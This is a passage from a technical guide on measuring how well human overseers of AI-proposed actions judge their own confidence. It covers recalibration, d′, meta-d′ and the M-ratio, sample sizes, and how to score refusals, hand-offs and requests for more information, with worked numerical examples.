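C's overconfidence is easy to correct. Once the tester knows that C is right 90 per cent of the time when it says 95, and 50 per cent of the time when it says 80, they can replace the stated numbers with the true ones, and C's Brier score falls from 0.216 to B's 0.17. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Siegert with interpreting Murphy's calibration term as the amount by which recalibration would lower the score. Subtracting C's average overconfidence of 17.5 points from every stated confidence would give 77.5 and 62.5 per cent, and would only lower the score to 0.186.

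Guo and colleagues describe several methods that also suit people's ratings. Histogram binning replaces each stated number with the share of right answers in its bin, as in C's case. Isotonic regression does something similar but never lets the corrected number fall as the stated one rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(*az* + *b*)), where *z* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

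For C, *a* = 1.41 and *b* = −1.95 turn 95 per cent into 90 and 80 into 50. A stated confidence of exactly 100 per cent has no finite *z*, so the tester has to cap it at, say, 99. Kumar and colleagues explain that histogram binning needs more data as the number of levels grows, but fitting a curve doesn't. With only 100 or so cases and many different stated numbers, the curve is usually the safer choice.

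No such correction helps A, because every answer carries the same number and would still do so after correction. Recalibration can't improve B's numbers either, because nothing in them shows which 25 of the 50 guesses are wrong. Zhu and Ebert, who write about checking weather forecasts, say that in general statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. An overseer like A needs to learn something about the individual cases, perhaps from a better explanation.

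Correcting the numbers helps only if someone uses the corrected numbers. If a rule sends every case below 80 per cent to a colleague, the tester can catch C's guesses by applying the rule to C's corrected confidence. But if C decides when to ask, the correction doesn't help, because C will still feel 80 per cent sure of the guesses. The correction may also stop being accurate on the job, because the test contained extra AI errors and C may get a different share of answers right at the same level of confidence when those errors are absent.

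People can also become better calibrated without learning which of their answers to doubt. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback. They then judged another 100, and after each one they saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 94 per cent of the time. A third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another third saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

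In a final test without the AI, the calibration term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that had seen the cautious AI, and had barely changed in the other two. Resolution rose slightly in that group, but not reliably more than in the others, and accuracy improved by 3 or 4 points in all three. When the researchers recalibrated everyone's answers to remove any general shift in confidence, hardly any improvement remained, and participants who had seen probabilities gained no more than those who hadn't. The participants had apparently become more cautious overall without learning which cells were hard. They gave the probability of a blast, not their confidence in an answer, so resolution here also reflects their skill at recognising cells. Still, an explanation in a hesitant tone might similarly improve overseers' calibration without teaching them anything about the case.

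### How few cases mislead

Real overseers' results will be noisier than those of the invented overseers. Suppose an overseer who reports 70 per cent confidence is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run. Over ten such cases, the share they get right will differ from 70 per cent by 11 percentage points on average. The average difference falls to about 5 points over 50 cases and to under 3 over 200.

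Expected calibration error counts each of these misses as a fault, in either direction, so it makes well-calibrated people look worse calibrated than they are. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated source of confidence ratings, scored samples of 200 cases in 15 bins of equal width, and consistently measured a large error. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate results.

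Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more real errors cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) analyses this trade-off for continuous forecasts. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a limit on the total error that is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases. By that rule, a test with eight times as many cases should have only twice as many bins.

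A simulation can show how much calibration error to expect from noise. A computer marks each answer right or wrong at random, using the overseer's stated confidence as the probability of being right, then calculates the calibration error. It repeats this many times. A perfectly calibrated person who gave C's ratings would show an average error of about 3.5 points, so C's error of 17.5 is clearly too large to be noise alone. Most of the evidence that C was miscalibrated comes from the cases marked 80 per cent. C was right on 45 of the 50 cases marked 95 per cent, which is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 79 to 96 per cent, so the test can't show that C was overconfident on those cases.

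Small groups of cases also make people look more discerning than they are. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and assigns ten levels of confidence at random, each to ten cases, will get a resolution term of about 0.019 on average. That is almost half of B's, even though this person's confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Recalibration also looks more effective than it is if the tester fits the correction and scores it on the same cases, because the correction fits the noise too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting the score on a single sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. The tester should fit the correction on some cases and score it on others.

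The type 2 area avoids bins but still requires enough right and wrong answers. B's 0.74 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.83, and with 5 errors instead of 30 the interval would be much wider. Rahnev calculated 17 measures of metacognition, including the area and gamma, separately from the odd and even rounds of the same experiments. Scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 rounds, and at 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed less well, and even with 400 rounds no measure had a reliability above 0.75. A single session of 100 cases can therefore contribute to a comparison between groups, but is weak grounds for choosing one overseer over another.

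## Separating self-knowledge from skill at the task

The type 2 area can rise substantially when only the overseer's skill at the task improves. For example, an overseer might know the answer in 20 cases out of 100 and guess in the other 80, and always be sure when they know and unsure when they guess. If half the guesses are right, they get 60 answers right and 40 wrong, and their type 2 area is 0.67. If a better explanation then lets them know 60 answers and guess only 40, again half right, they get 80 right and the area rises to 0.88, although they could tell knowledge from guesswork perfectly both times.

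The area rises because there are fewer guesses. Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even someone with ideal self-knowledge can't predict which of their guesses will be right.

People who do no better than chance at a task may sometimes still know when they are right. *Blind Insight* (2014) describes 33 people who did no better than chance in the first three-quarters of a task. In the last quarter, their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, about as well as the confidence of people who had done better than chance. The effect was modest and the group was small, but the result suggests that confidence can draw on information that people did not use in choosing their answers.

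### Measuring skill with d′

To correct for skill, a tester needs to know how much self-knowledge a given level of skill allows. Signal detection theory provides an estimate. It assumes that each case gives the overseer an impression of danger. Unsafe actions give stronger impressions on average, but some safe actions seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones. In the simplest version, the impressions from safe and unsafe actions form two bell curves of equal width, and the overseer answers "unsafe" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

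The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). The tester can calculate it from two shares:

d′ = *z*(share of unsafe actions called unsafe) − *z*(share of safe actions called unsafe).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is −1 for 16 per cent, −0.5 for 31 per cent, 0 for 50 per cent, 0.5 for 69 per cent and 1 for 84 per cent. An overseer who labels 69 per cent of the unsafe actions and 31 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1.0. With 84 and 16 per cent, d′ is 2.0. An overseer who guesses has a d′ of zero.

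Unlike accuracy, d′ does not depend on how cautious the overseer is. Suppose the first overseer becomes more cautious and now labels as unsafe 84 per cent of the unsafe actions and 50 per cent of the safe ones. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, their accuracy falls from 69 to 67 per cent, but d′ stays at 1.0 because their threshold has moved while their ability to tell the actions apart is unchanged.

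### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The theory also predicts that people will be more confident in an answer the farther the impression behind it falls from the threshold, on either side. In this theory, an ideal observer bases their confidence on the same impression as their answer, with no added error. Such an observer's d′ and threshold determine their whole type 2 ROC curve.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, ran this calculation backwards. They start from a person's confidence ratings and ask what d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them. The answer is called meta-d′. Because it is in the same units as d′, the tester can divide one by the other:

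M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

The M-ratio is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that someone's confidence is as informative as the theory allows for their level of skill.

Suppose an overseer reads short explanations of 200 actions, half of them safe, then judges whether each action is safe and says whether they are sure. They then do the same for 200 similar actions with fuller explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they are equally accurate on safe and unsafe actions.

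| | Short explanations | Fuller explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 88 | 126 |
| Right and unsure | 50 | 42 |
| Wrong and unsure | 34 | 16 |
| Wrong and sure | 28 | 16 |

With short explanations, the overseer is right 69 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.0. They are sure of 64 per cent of their right answers and 45 per cent of their wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.0 who was sure of 64 per cent of their right answers would be sure of only 41 per cent of their wrong ones. The tester lowers the ideal observer's d′ until these two percentages match the overseer's. The matching value, about 0.8, is the overseer's meta-d′.

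With fuller explanations, the overseer is right 84 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of 2.0. They are sure of 75 per cent of their right answers and 50 per cent of their wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.0 who was sure of the same share of right answers would be sure of only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of about 1.2 would match the overseer on both percentages.

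| Measure | Short | Fuller | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.0 | 2.0 | How well can the overseer tell safe actions from unsafe ones? |
| Meta-d′ | 0.8 | 1.2 | How well does their confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? |
| M-ratio | 0.8 | 0.6 | How good is that separation for someone of their skill? |

With the fuller explanations, meta-d′ has improved, which matters to a manager who wants to know which answers a colleague should check. But the M-ratio has fallen, and it is the better measure for a tester who wants to know whether the explanations made the overseer a better judge of their own answers. The overseer now makes 16 confident mistakes instead of 28, but is sure of a larger share of the mistakes that remain. A tester who reported only meta-d′ would credit the explanations with improving self-knowledge, even though meta-d′ rose less than the gain in skill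 should have raised it.

Fleming and Lau take an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30 per cent of the evidence behind the answer is lost when the person judges their confidence. Rahnev warns against assuming this, because other factors can move the ratio below or above 1, including a mixture of easy and hard cases and confidence thresholds that shift during the session.

The M-ratio also depends on very few answers. With short explanations, the overseer was sure of 28 of their 62 wrong answers, while an ideal observer would have been sure of about 25. That difference of about three ratings out of 200 separates an M-ratio of 0.8 from a perfect one.

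### Fitting the model to real ratings

The search for meta-d′ is more complicated when overseers state a probability, because they use more than two levels of confidence. The tester first makes a table that counts the cases for each combination of truth, answer and confidence level. With six levels, from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, the table has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 cells. The tester then calculates d′ and the main threshold from the answers, ignoring confidence.

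Next, a program estimates the meta-d′ that best fits the ratings, along with the confidence thresholds, the points at which an impression becomes strong enough for a 60, a 70 and so on. Six levels need five thresholds for each of the two answers, so with meta-d′ the program estimates 11 numbers. For each set of candidate values, the model gives the probability *p* of each confidence level, given the truth and the overseer's answer. The program chooses the values that make the observed counts *n* most probable, by maximising the product of *p*ⁿ over all the cells.

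A session of 100 cases gives only about four per cell, and far fewer in cells such as "unsafe, called safe, 100 per cent sure". It helps to merge neighbouring confidence levels into three or four before fitting, and to decide how to merge them before seeing the results. Some cells may still be empty, and *z* is infinite for shares of 0 and 100 per cent. A common remedy is to add a small number, such as 0.25, to every cell. With 24 cells, this adds six imaginary cases, spread evenly over right and wrong answers and over high and low confidence. In a test of 50 cases, that is enough to distort the result.

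*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a method called hierarchical fitting, which needs no imaginary cases. It fits everyone in a group together and assumes that the logarithms of their M-ratios follow a bell curve. It estimates the centre and width of that curve along with each person's M-ratio. Someone with few or erratic ratings has little influence on the group estimates, and the model pulls their own estimate towards the group average.

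The output is a large set of plausible values for the group's M-ratio. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent of them shows how uncertain the estimate is. The program produces these values in several separate runs, or chains, and the tester must check that the runs agree. Fleming's software reports a statistic for this, R-hat, which should be below 1.1. To compare two groups, the tester checks whether the 95 per cent range for the difference between them excludes zero. Entering the individual estimates from a hierarchical fit into an ordinary t-test is a mistake, because the model has used each person's data to adjust everyone else's estimate.

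Fleming tested the method on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was known. Fitting each person separately and averaging the results gave too many false alarms with fewer than about 200 trials per person. This approach also tended to underestimate the ratio when d′ was low and overestimate it when d′ was high. The hierarchical method kept false alarms under control with as few as about 50 trials. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so real overseers may need more trials.

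In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 people four tasks of 40 questions each, one of them on general knowledge. They had planned to use the type 2 area, but changed to the M-ratio because skill differed between people and tasks. In five of the six pairs of tasks, people with a higher M-ratio on one task tended to have a higher M-ratio on the other. These short tests were enough to find a pattern across the group, but 40 questions would be far too few to score any of these people individually.

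### How well the M-ratio removes skill

Rahnev's assessment of 17 measures gives the broadest check of whether such corrections work. It used six existing datasets in which people made simple visual judgments with two possible answers, such as whether a grid held more Xs or more Os. Five of the measures make no correction for skill, among them the type 2 area, gamma and meta-d′. Rahnev created ten more by dividing each of these five by the value that signal detection theory predicts for the person's skill, or subtracting that value from it. For meta-d′, the predicted value is d′. The last two measures come from models of noise in confidence.

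In three of the datasets, Rahnev could compare easy and hard rounds. All five uncorrected measures were much higher on the easy ones, by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations on average. Division shrank this difference and slightly reversed it, so people looked a little worse at judging themselves on easy rounds. For the M-ratio, the reversed difference was 0.18 standard deviations. Subtraction overcorrected more, by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

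Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ fails to separate self-knowledge from skill at the task. In an extreme case, someone picks confidence ratings at random, so their meta-d′ is zero whatever their skill. The difference is then −1 when d′ is 1 and −2 when d′ is 2, so they seem to get worse at judging themselves as they get better at the task. The M-ratio is zero in both cases, as it should be.

Guggenmos found a similar small overcorrection in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments that provided data from 6,912 people. The M-ratio fell slightly as d′ rose, and fell more steeply with hierarchical fitting. Part of the drop from 0.8 to 0.6 in the worked example could therefore come from the measure itself. In Guggenmos's simulations, the M-ratio also fell towards zero as d′ approached zero, although there was little sign of this in the real data. If the effect is real, an explanation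 that lifts overseers from near guessing to moderate skill could raise their M-ratio without improving their self-knowledge.

These problems probably arise because extra noise enters people's confidence after they have chosen an answer. Meta-d′ measures the total loss of accuracy in confidence but can't identify its source. Some models describe the noise directly. In one, the thresholds for high and low confidence vary from case to case without changing the answer, and the score, called meta-noise, is the amount of variation. In another, people are unsure how reliable their own impressions are, and the score, called meta-uncertainty, is the size of that doubt. Researchers have not settled on one account. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compared 14 models in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*

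Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, with one of the noise scores as a check when skill differs between conditions. Meta-uncertainty is useful for this check because it errs in the opposite direction from the M-ratio as tasks get easier, but it is the noisiest of the 17 measures. If both scores show that an explanation improved self-knowledge, the M-ratio's slight overcorrection is unlikely to be the reason.

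The noise may matter most when an overseer is most confident. In *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, Shekhar and Rahnev found that metacognitive ability was lower at higher confidence ratings, across five datasets and four measures. If the same is true of overseers, an overall score will make the difference between "90 per cent sure" and "100 per cent sure" look more informative than it is.

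### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases needed depends on whether the tester wants to compare people or detect a change in the same people. Comparing people requires reliability, meaning that those who score high on one occasion also score high on another. Reliability depends partly on how much people differ. If every overseer had a true M-ratio of 0.8, two sets of scores would not correlate, however accurate each measurement was. Detecting a change within a person requires precision, meaning that repeated measurements of that person are close together.

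Rahnev's correlations of 0.42 and 0.86 between odd and even rounds came from 50 and 100 rounds in each half, so a full test needed 200 rounds to reach the higher figure. In a single dataset of 70 people, the M-ratio's agreement from one day to another was only 0.23 with 100 rounds a day and 0.42 with 400, where 1 is perfect. Agreement for d′ reached 0.84 with 400 rounds, so people's skill was far more stable than their M-ratio.

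To test the precision of the scores, Rahnev altered a few ratings by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. Altering 2 per cent of the ratings reduced the scores by half a standard deviation with 100 rounds and by a full one with 400, where the standard deviation is how much a score varies between sets of rounds from the same person. A small loss of self-knowledge would therefore be hard to detect in one overseer from 100 cases, though it could show up in the average of many overseers.

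Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within people, and ideally at least 400 for comparing people with each other. The task should also be fairly easy, with a d′ above 1, because M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and dividing by a small number makes it unstable. If d′ is 0.2, a meta-d′ of 0.1 gives an M-ratio of 0.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.4 gives 2, and that difference may be pure noise. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, reliability rose from about 0.4 when people were right 60 per cent of the time to about 0.8 when they were right 80 per cent of the time.

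Few organisations can give each overseer 400 realistic cases, since reading one explanation may take several minutes. With 50 to 100 cases each, the tester can estimate a group's M-ratio by hierarchical fitting, but shouldn't use the results to rank or select individuals. Pooling everyone's ratings in one table is not a good substitute for hierarchical fitting. If skilled overseers give high confidence ratings and unskilled ones give low ratings, confidence will track accuracy in the pooled table even if no individual can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

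A study might need fewer cases if overseers gave their answer and confidence in a single response, such as by marking a line that runs from "certainly unsafe" to "certainly safe". Guggenmos found that the M-ratio had an average reliability of 0.83 in experiments that collected both together and 0.51 in those that collected confidence separately. But the experiments also used different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Overseers would also lose any benefit of committing to an answer before judging it.

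### Cases of mixed difficulty

The M-ratio assumes that all cases are equally hard, so mixing difficulty levels inflates it too. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example in which half the trials are impossible and half are trivial, so anyone can give low confidence to the first half and high confidence to the second.

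Milder mixtures have a smaller effect. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged the contrast of striped patches while a computer kept adjusting the difficulty. The average M-ratio was 0.18 higher when the analysis included all 500 rounds than when it included only the rounds at each person's most common contrast. The increase was largest for the people whose rounds had varied most.

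An explanation can create such a mixture by itself, because overseers may follow it completely in some cases and not at all in others. The overseer who knew 60 answers and guessed 40 was sure of three-quarters of their right answers and none of their wrong ones. No ideal observer with a finite d′ could match that, so their M-ratio would be infinite. A rise in the M-ratio may therefore mean that a new explanation made some cases easy and left others hard. Giving both groups the same cases doesn't prevent this, because how hard each case is depends on the explanation they read.

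Rahnev and Fleming advise calculating the score separately at each level of difficulty and then averaging. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* describes an experiment that did this with 90 easy and 90 hard trials per person. A test of 100 cases is too small for five levels, but two may be possible if the tester fits the whole group's data together. The meta-noise and meta-uncertainty models can estimate one score across several levels, although this requires custom programming.

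The scores within each level leave out the ability to notice that a case is hard, so the tester should also report the type 2 area for all cases together, which includes it. If the area is high overall but close to 0.5 within each level, the overseer can recognise hard cases but can't tell which of those they got wrong.

### Cases with more than two answers

Meta-d′ doesn't apply to oversight questions with many possible answers, such as which line of a script deletes the wrong file, because its statistical model requires two kinds of case and two possible answers. Cacioli's (2026) *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* measured how well four language models' confidence tracked whether their answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. An earlier version reported M-ratios, which Cacioli later withdrew. With no two-way choice to measure, d′ and meta-d′ had both been calculated from the same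 table of confidence and correctness, which forced the ratio close to 1.

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023). It is the share of the tester's uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the confidence rating. It works with any number of possible answers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) found that measures of this kind correlated strongly with the M-ratio in two face-matching experiments.

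The measure is still not a substitute for the M-ratio. In the worked example, it rises from 2.4 per cent with short explanations to 4.3 per cent with fuller ones, while the M-ratio falls. The measure accounts for there being less uncertainty to remove when most answers are right, but not for how much self-knowledge the overseer's skill makes possible. A tester who wants to correct for skill should therefore rewrite the question so that it has two possible answers, for example by pointing to one line and asking whether it is safe.

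Even then, the standard model may fit badly. Mazancieux and colleagues chose tasks in which people picked the correct option from two, partly because self-knowledge may differ between "yes" and "no" answers. An overseer who approves or refuses a single action gives a yes-or-no answer. Unsafe actions may also vary more than safe ones, since a script can fail in many ways. If so, the model's two bell curves would have different widths.

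Fleming suggests the type 2 area for questions that must have many answers. It is also the better choice when overseers are close to guessing, or when the only aim is to decide whose confidence can be used to sort cases. The tester can also use it to determine whether one explanation gives more self-knowledge than another, if overseers answer about equally well with both and the cases are equally mixed in difficulty. The tester can try to meet these conditions by using pilot sessions to choose slightly harder cases for the group with the better explanation, but the areas may then differ only because the groups saw different cases.

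## Testing when overseers refuse, pass a case on or ask for more

An overseer who is more confident when right than when wrong can still approve a case they doubt, so the tester also has to measure what overseers do when they have doubts. They may refuse the case, pass it on or ask for more information. The tester should record which of these they do, not just whether they approved, because each requires different knowledge.

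### Four alternatives to approving

The user in the file case might refuse the script because she has spotted a command that will crash her machine. She might also refuse it without seeing anything wrong, because she can't rule out a crash and the files can wait. She might pass the script to the colleague who writes code. Or she might ask the assistant which version of the operating system the script is for, because knowing that would let her decide.

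| What the overseer does | What they need to know | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of a fault | What is wrong with the action | Whether the action is unsafe and the fault they name is real |
| Refuses as a precaution | That the risk is too high for them to approve | Whether refusing such cases pays better, on average, than the alternatives |
| Passes the case on | That someone else is enough likelier to be right to justify the cost | Whether the overseer was wrong and the other person right |
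| Asks for a fact | What is missing, and how the answer would change the decision | Whether the fact was missing and decisive, and how far the answer improved accuracy |

To check these things, the tester needs the overseer to give their own answer and confidence for every case, including the ones they hand over, before choosing what to do. If they refuse, they either name the fault or tick "no particular fault". An overseer who refuses an unsafe script because of a harmless line has prevented a crash by luck, and would probably refuse a safe script that contained the same line.

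The colleague should also judge every case, without knowing which ones the overseer passed on. Passing a case on helps if the overseer's own answer was wrong and the colleague's was right. It wastes the colleague's time if both were right, and does harm if only the overseer was right. Passing a case back to the AI that made the proposal is the same as approving the proposal, and another AI with similar training may make the same mistakes.

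Scoring a request for information takes more preparation. Before the session, the tester lists the facts that would settle each case and notes which of them the explanation leaves out. A question is good if it asks for one of the missing facts. If it asks for a fact the explanation already contained, the overseer missed that fact. Before answering, the tester can also ask what the overseer would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question can't improve their decision.

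Almost any extra information may help a little, so the tester should also measure how much the overseer's choice of question contributed. In some randomly chosen cases, the overseer receives the most useful fact on the tester's list instead of a reply to their question. Suppose accuracy is 50 per cent before any help, 70 per cent after replies to the overseer's questions and 90 per cent after the listed facts. The overseer's questions then produced half the improvement that the listed facts did.

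When an overseer asks for more information, the reply must not contain the decision itself, or asking becomes a way of passing the case on. *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, a study of doctors diagnosing wrist injuries, made asking for information and passing the case on separate options. Doctors could request a CT scan, which gave them another image to interpret, or consult a senior physician, which gave them the correct diagnosis.

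The doctors could also answer "I don't know". The study counted this response as wrong when calculating average correctness, but left it out when calculating how well doctors told fractures from bruises. Counting it as wrong penalises admitting uncertainty as heavily as making a mistake. Leaving it out lets doctors improve their scores by answering only the easy cases. A tester can avoid both problems by reporting coverage, the share of cases the overseer decides, together with selective accuracy, the share of those decisions that are right.

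### Koriat and Goldsmith's model

Memory researchers faced the same problem with witnesses and students who may say that they don't know. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of how people decide whether to answer. A person finds their best answer and estimates the probability that it is right. They give the answer if that probability reaches a threshold and otherwise withhold it. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. For an overseer, withholding an answer corresponds to passing the case on.

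The results then depend on *monitoring effectiveness* (another name for metacognitive sensitivity), *control sensitivity* (how closely the person's choices follow those probabilities) and where the person sets the threshold. Each can fail separately and needs its own remedy. Overseers with poor monitoring may need a better explanation. Those with low control sensitivity doubt the right cases but approve them anyway. Those with a badly placed threshold need to know the consequences of mistakes.

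Koriat and Goldsmith first simulated a person who was right on half of all questions and whose estimates were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. A threshold of 50 per cent raises this person's selective accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent, but lowers the share of all questions they answer correctly from 50 to 41 per cent. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent brings selective accuracy to 95 per cent but reduces that share to 17 per cent, so each point of accuracy gained in this second step loses more correct answers than in the first.

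The effect of withholding answers depended on the quality of monitoring. When the person's estimates were unrelated to whether the answers were right, withholding some left accuracy at 50 per cent and reduced the number of right answers. When the person knew exactly which answers were right, withholding the rest raised accuracy to 100 per cent without losing any right answers.

### Forced answers, then free choice

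Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. The students first had to answer every question and state the probability that each answer was right. They then retook the test, but could skip questions. A right answer now earned one shekel, and a wrong one lost either one shekel or ten.

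| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of all questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, forced | 100% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Written, small penalty | 50% | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Written, large penalty | 43% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options, forced | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Five options, small penalty | 55% | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Five options, large penalty | 47% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

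The students who faced the larger penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this across both kinds of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised selective accuracy from 81.4 to 88.7 per cent and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6 to 39.1 per cent. Without the adjustment, the larger penalty does not appear to lower that share among students who wrote their own answers.

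They estimated each student's threshold by trying every probability the student had used and keeping the one that best predicted which answers the student gave. A single threshold per person predicted 92 per cent of the choices. The average threshold was 61 per cent with the small penalty and 84 per cent with the large one. A well-calibrated person who wanted to earn as much as possible would have used 50 and 91 per cent. Students therefore adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. The method tends to place thresholds slightly too high, which may explain part of the gap between 61 and 50.

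A second experiment tested what happens when monitoring fails. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Letting students skip questions raised accuracy from 28 to 75 per cent on the ordinary questions, but only from 12 to 21 per cent on the deceptive ones, well below the 50 per cent they needed to avoid losing money. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith compiled a set of other questions that students got right only 11 per cent of the time. Letting students skip raised accuracy on those to 63 per cent.

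On the deceptive questions, the students relied on their confidence to decide whether to give an answer, even though it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The gamma correlation between confidence and giving the answer was 0.88, while the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.26.

Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat say in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* that later studies typically found correlations of 0.95 or higher between confidence and the decision to answer. The correlations were lower among older adults and people with schizophrenia. But skipping a quiz question is easier than interrupting a colleague or delaying a project, so a tester shouldn't assume that overseers will act on their doubts as consistently.

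The order of the two stages also matters. In the second experiment, the average threshold was 75 per cent for students who had to answer everything first and 56 per cent for those who began with free choice. Stating a probability first may similarly make overseers more careful than they would be on the job. The tester can check for this by having half of the overseers first choose what to do and then give their answer and confidence, before they see any reply or learn what the colleague thinks.

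### Higham's signal-detection alternative

Philip Higham's *No Special K!* (2007) showed that a tester can study these choices without asking for probabilities. Participants answered questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and lost either a quarter of a point or four points for each error. They also gave their best guesses to the questions they would have skipped. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) used a single-pass version, in which people answer every question and mark each answer "go for points" or "guess". Only answers marked "go for points" count towards the score.

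The tester then calculates the type 2 hit and false alarm rates, treating "go for points" as high confidence. If overseer B from the scoring example decides only the 50 cases marked 90 per cent, the rates are again 64 and 17 per cent. The difference between their *z* values, about 1.3, is a type 2 d′, another measure of B's metacognitive sensitivity.

The two approaches treat overconfidence differently. Suppose C, whose stated confidence is never below 80 per cent, intends to pass on any case where it is below 76 per cent. C then decides every case, so both rates are 100 per cent, and Higham's method gives an extremely lax threshold. Koriat and Goldsmith's method also shows that C is overconfident by 17.5 points. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, argues that a tester using signal-detection measures can therefore mistake a change in monitoring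 for a change in control. The tester might then tell C to be more careful, when C already has a sensible rule and needs more accurate confidence.

Goldsmith was defending his own method, which also has a weakness. If overseers start saying 70 per cent where they used to say 80, but feel as sure as before and make the same choices, their thresholds will seem to have fallen by 10 points. Higham's measures avoid this problem because they use only the choices. Goldsmith suggests checking whether stated confidence and the estimated threshold fell by the same amount. If they didn't, a change in how overseers use the scale can't be the whole explanation. If they did, overseers may have changed how they use the scale, or they may have become less confident and lowered their threshold to match.

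Higham's approach also assumes that people act on their sense of being right, so it can't measure control sensitivity. An overseer who is less confident when wrong but passes cases on at random looks the same as one whose confidence is random. A test of overseers should therefore collect both confidence and choices, and can use Higham's measures to check how people used the scale.

### The curve of selective accuracy against coverage

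Once the tester has an answer and a confidence rating for every case, they can calculate how well the overseer would have done at any threshold. They start with the cases the overseer was surest of, add the others in order of falling confidence, and plot selective accuracy against coverage at each step. B is right on 90 per cent of the 50 cases it was surest of and on 70 per cent of all 100. C has the same curve as B, and A's curve is flat.

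The tester then marks the overseer's actual coverage and accuracy on the plot. If C decides everything, C's point is on the curve but at the wrong end, with 70 per cent accuracy at full coverage. Someone with B's ratings who passed 50 cases on at random would reach about 70 per cent accuracy at half coverage, 20 points below the curve. That gap shows the overseer had useful doubts and didn't act on them. Koriat and Goldsmith drew similar plots, which they called quantity–accuracy profiles, with the threshold on the horizontal axis.

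Selective accuracy alone is a poor way to compare two explanations, because it usually rises when overseers pass more cases on. The tester should compare the explanations at the same coverage or plot selective accuracy against coverage for each. Approving an unsafe action also lowers selective accuracy no more than refusing a safe one does, so the tester should also report the share of unsafe actions that overseers approved.

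### Putting costs on the choices

The tester has to score each outcome to say which point on the curve is best. Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and passing a case on to a colleague loses 0.2. The last figure combines the expected score of the colleague's decision with a deduction for their time. For example, a colleague who is right 96 per cent of the time earns 0.8 points on average, so passing a case on loses 0.2 if the deduction is 1 point.

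An overseer who is right with probability *p* expects to earn *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, by deciding. That is better than −0.2 when *p* is above 0.76. If all three overseers follow this rule using their stated confidence, their totals over 100 cases are as follows:

| Overseer | Decided correctly | Decided wrongly | Passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | −20 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | +15 |
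| C | 70 | 30 | 0 | −50 |

A passes everything on, which is the best it can do without knowing which answers are wrong. B earns 35 more points because it can tell the guesses from the rest. C could have earned as much as B but loses 65 points because it is overconfident, which recalibration would correct.

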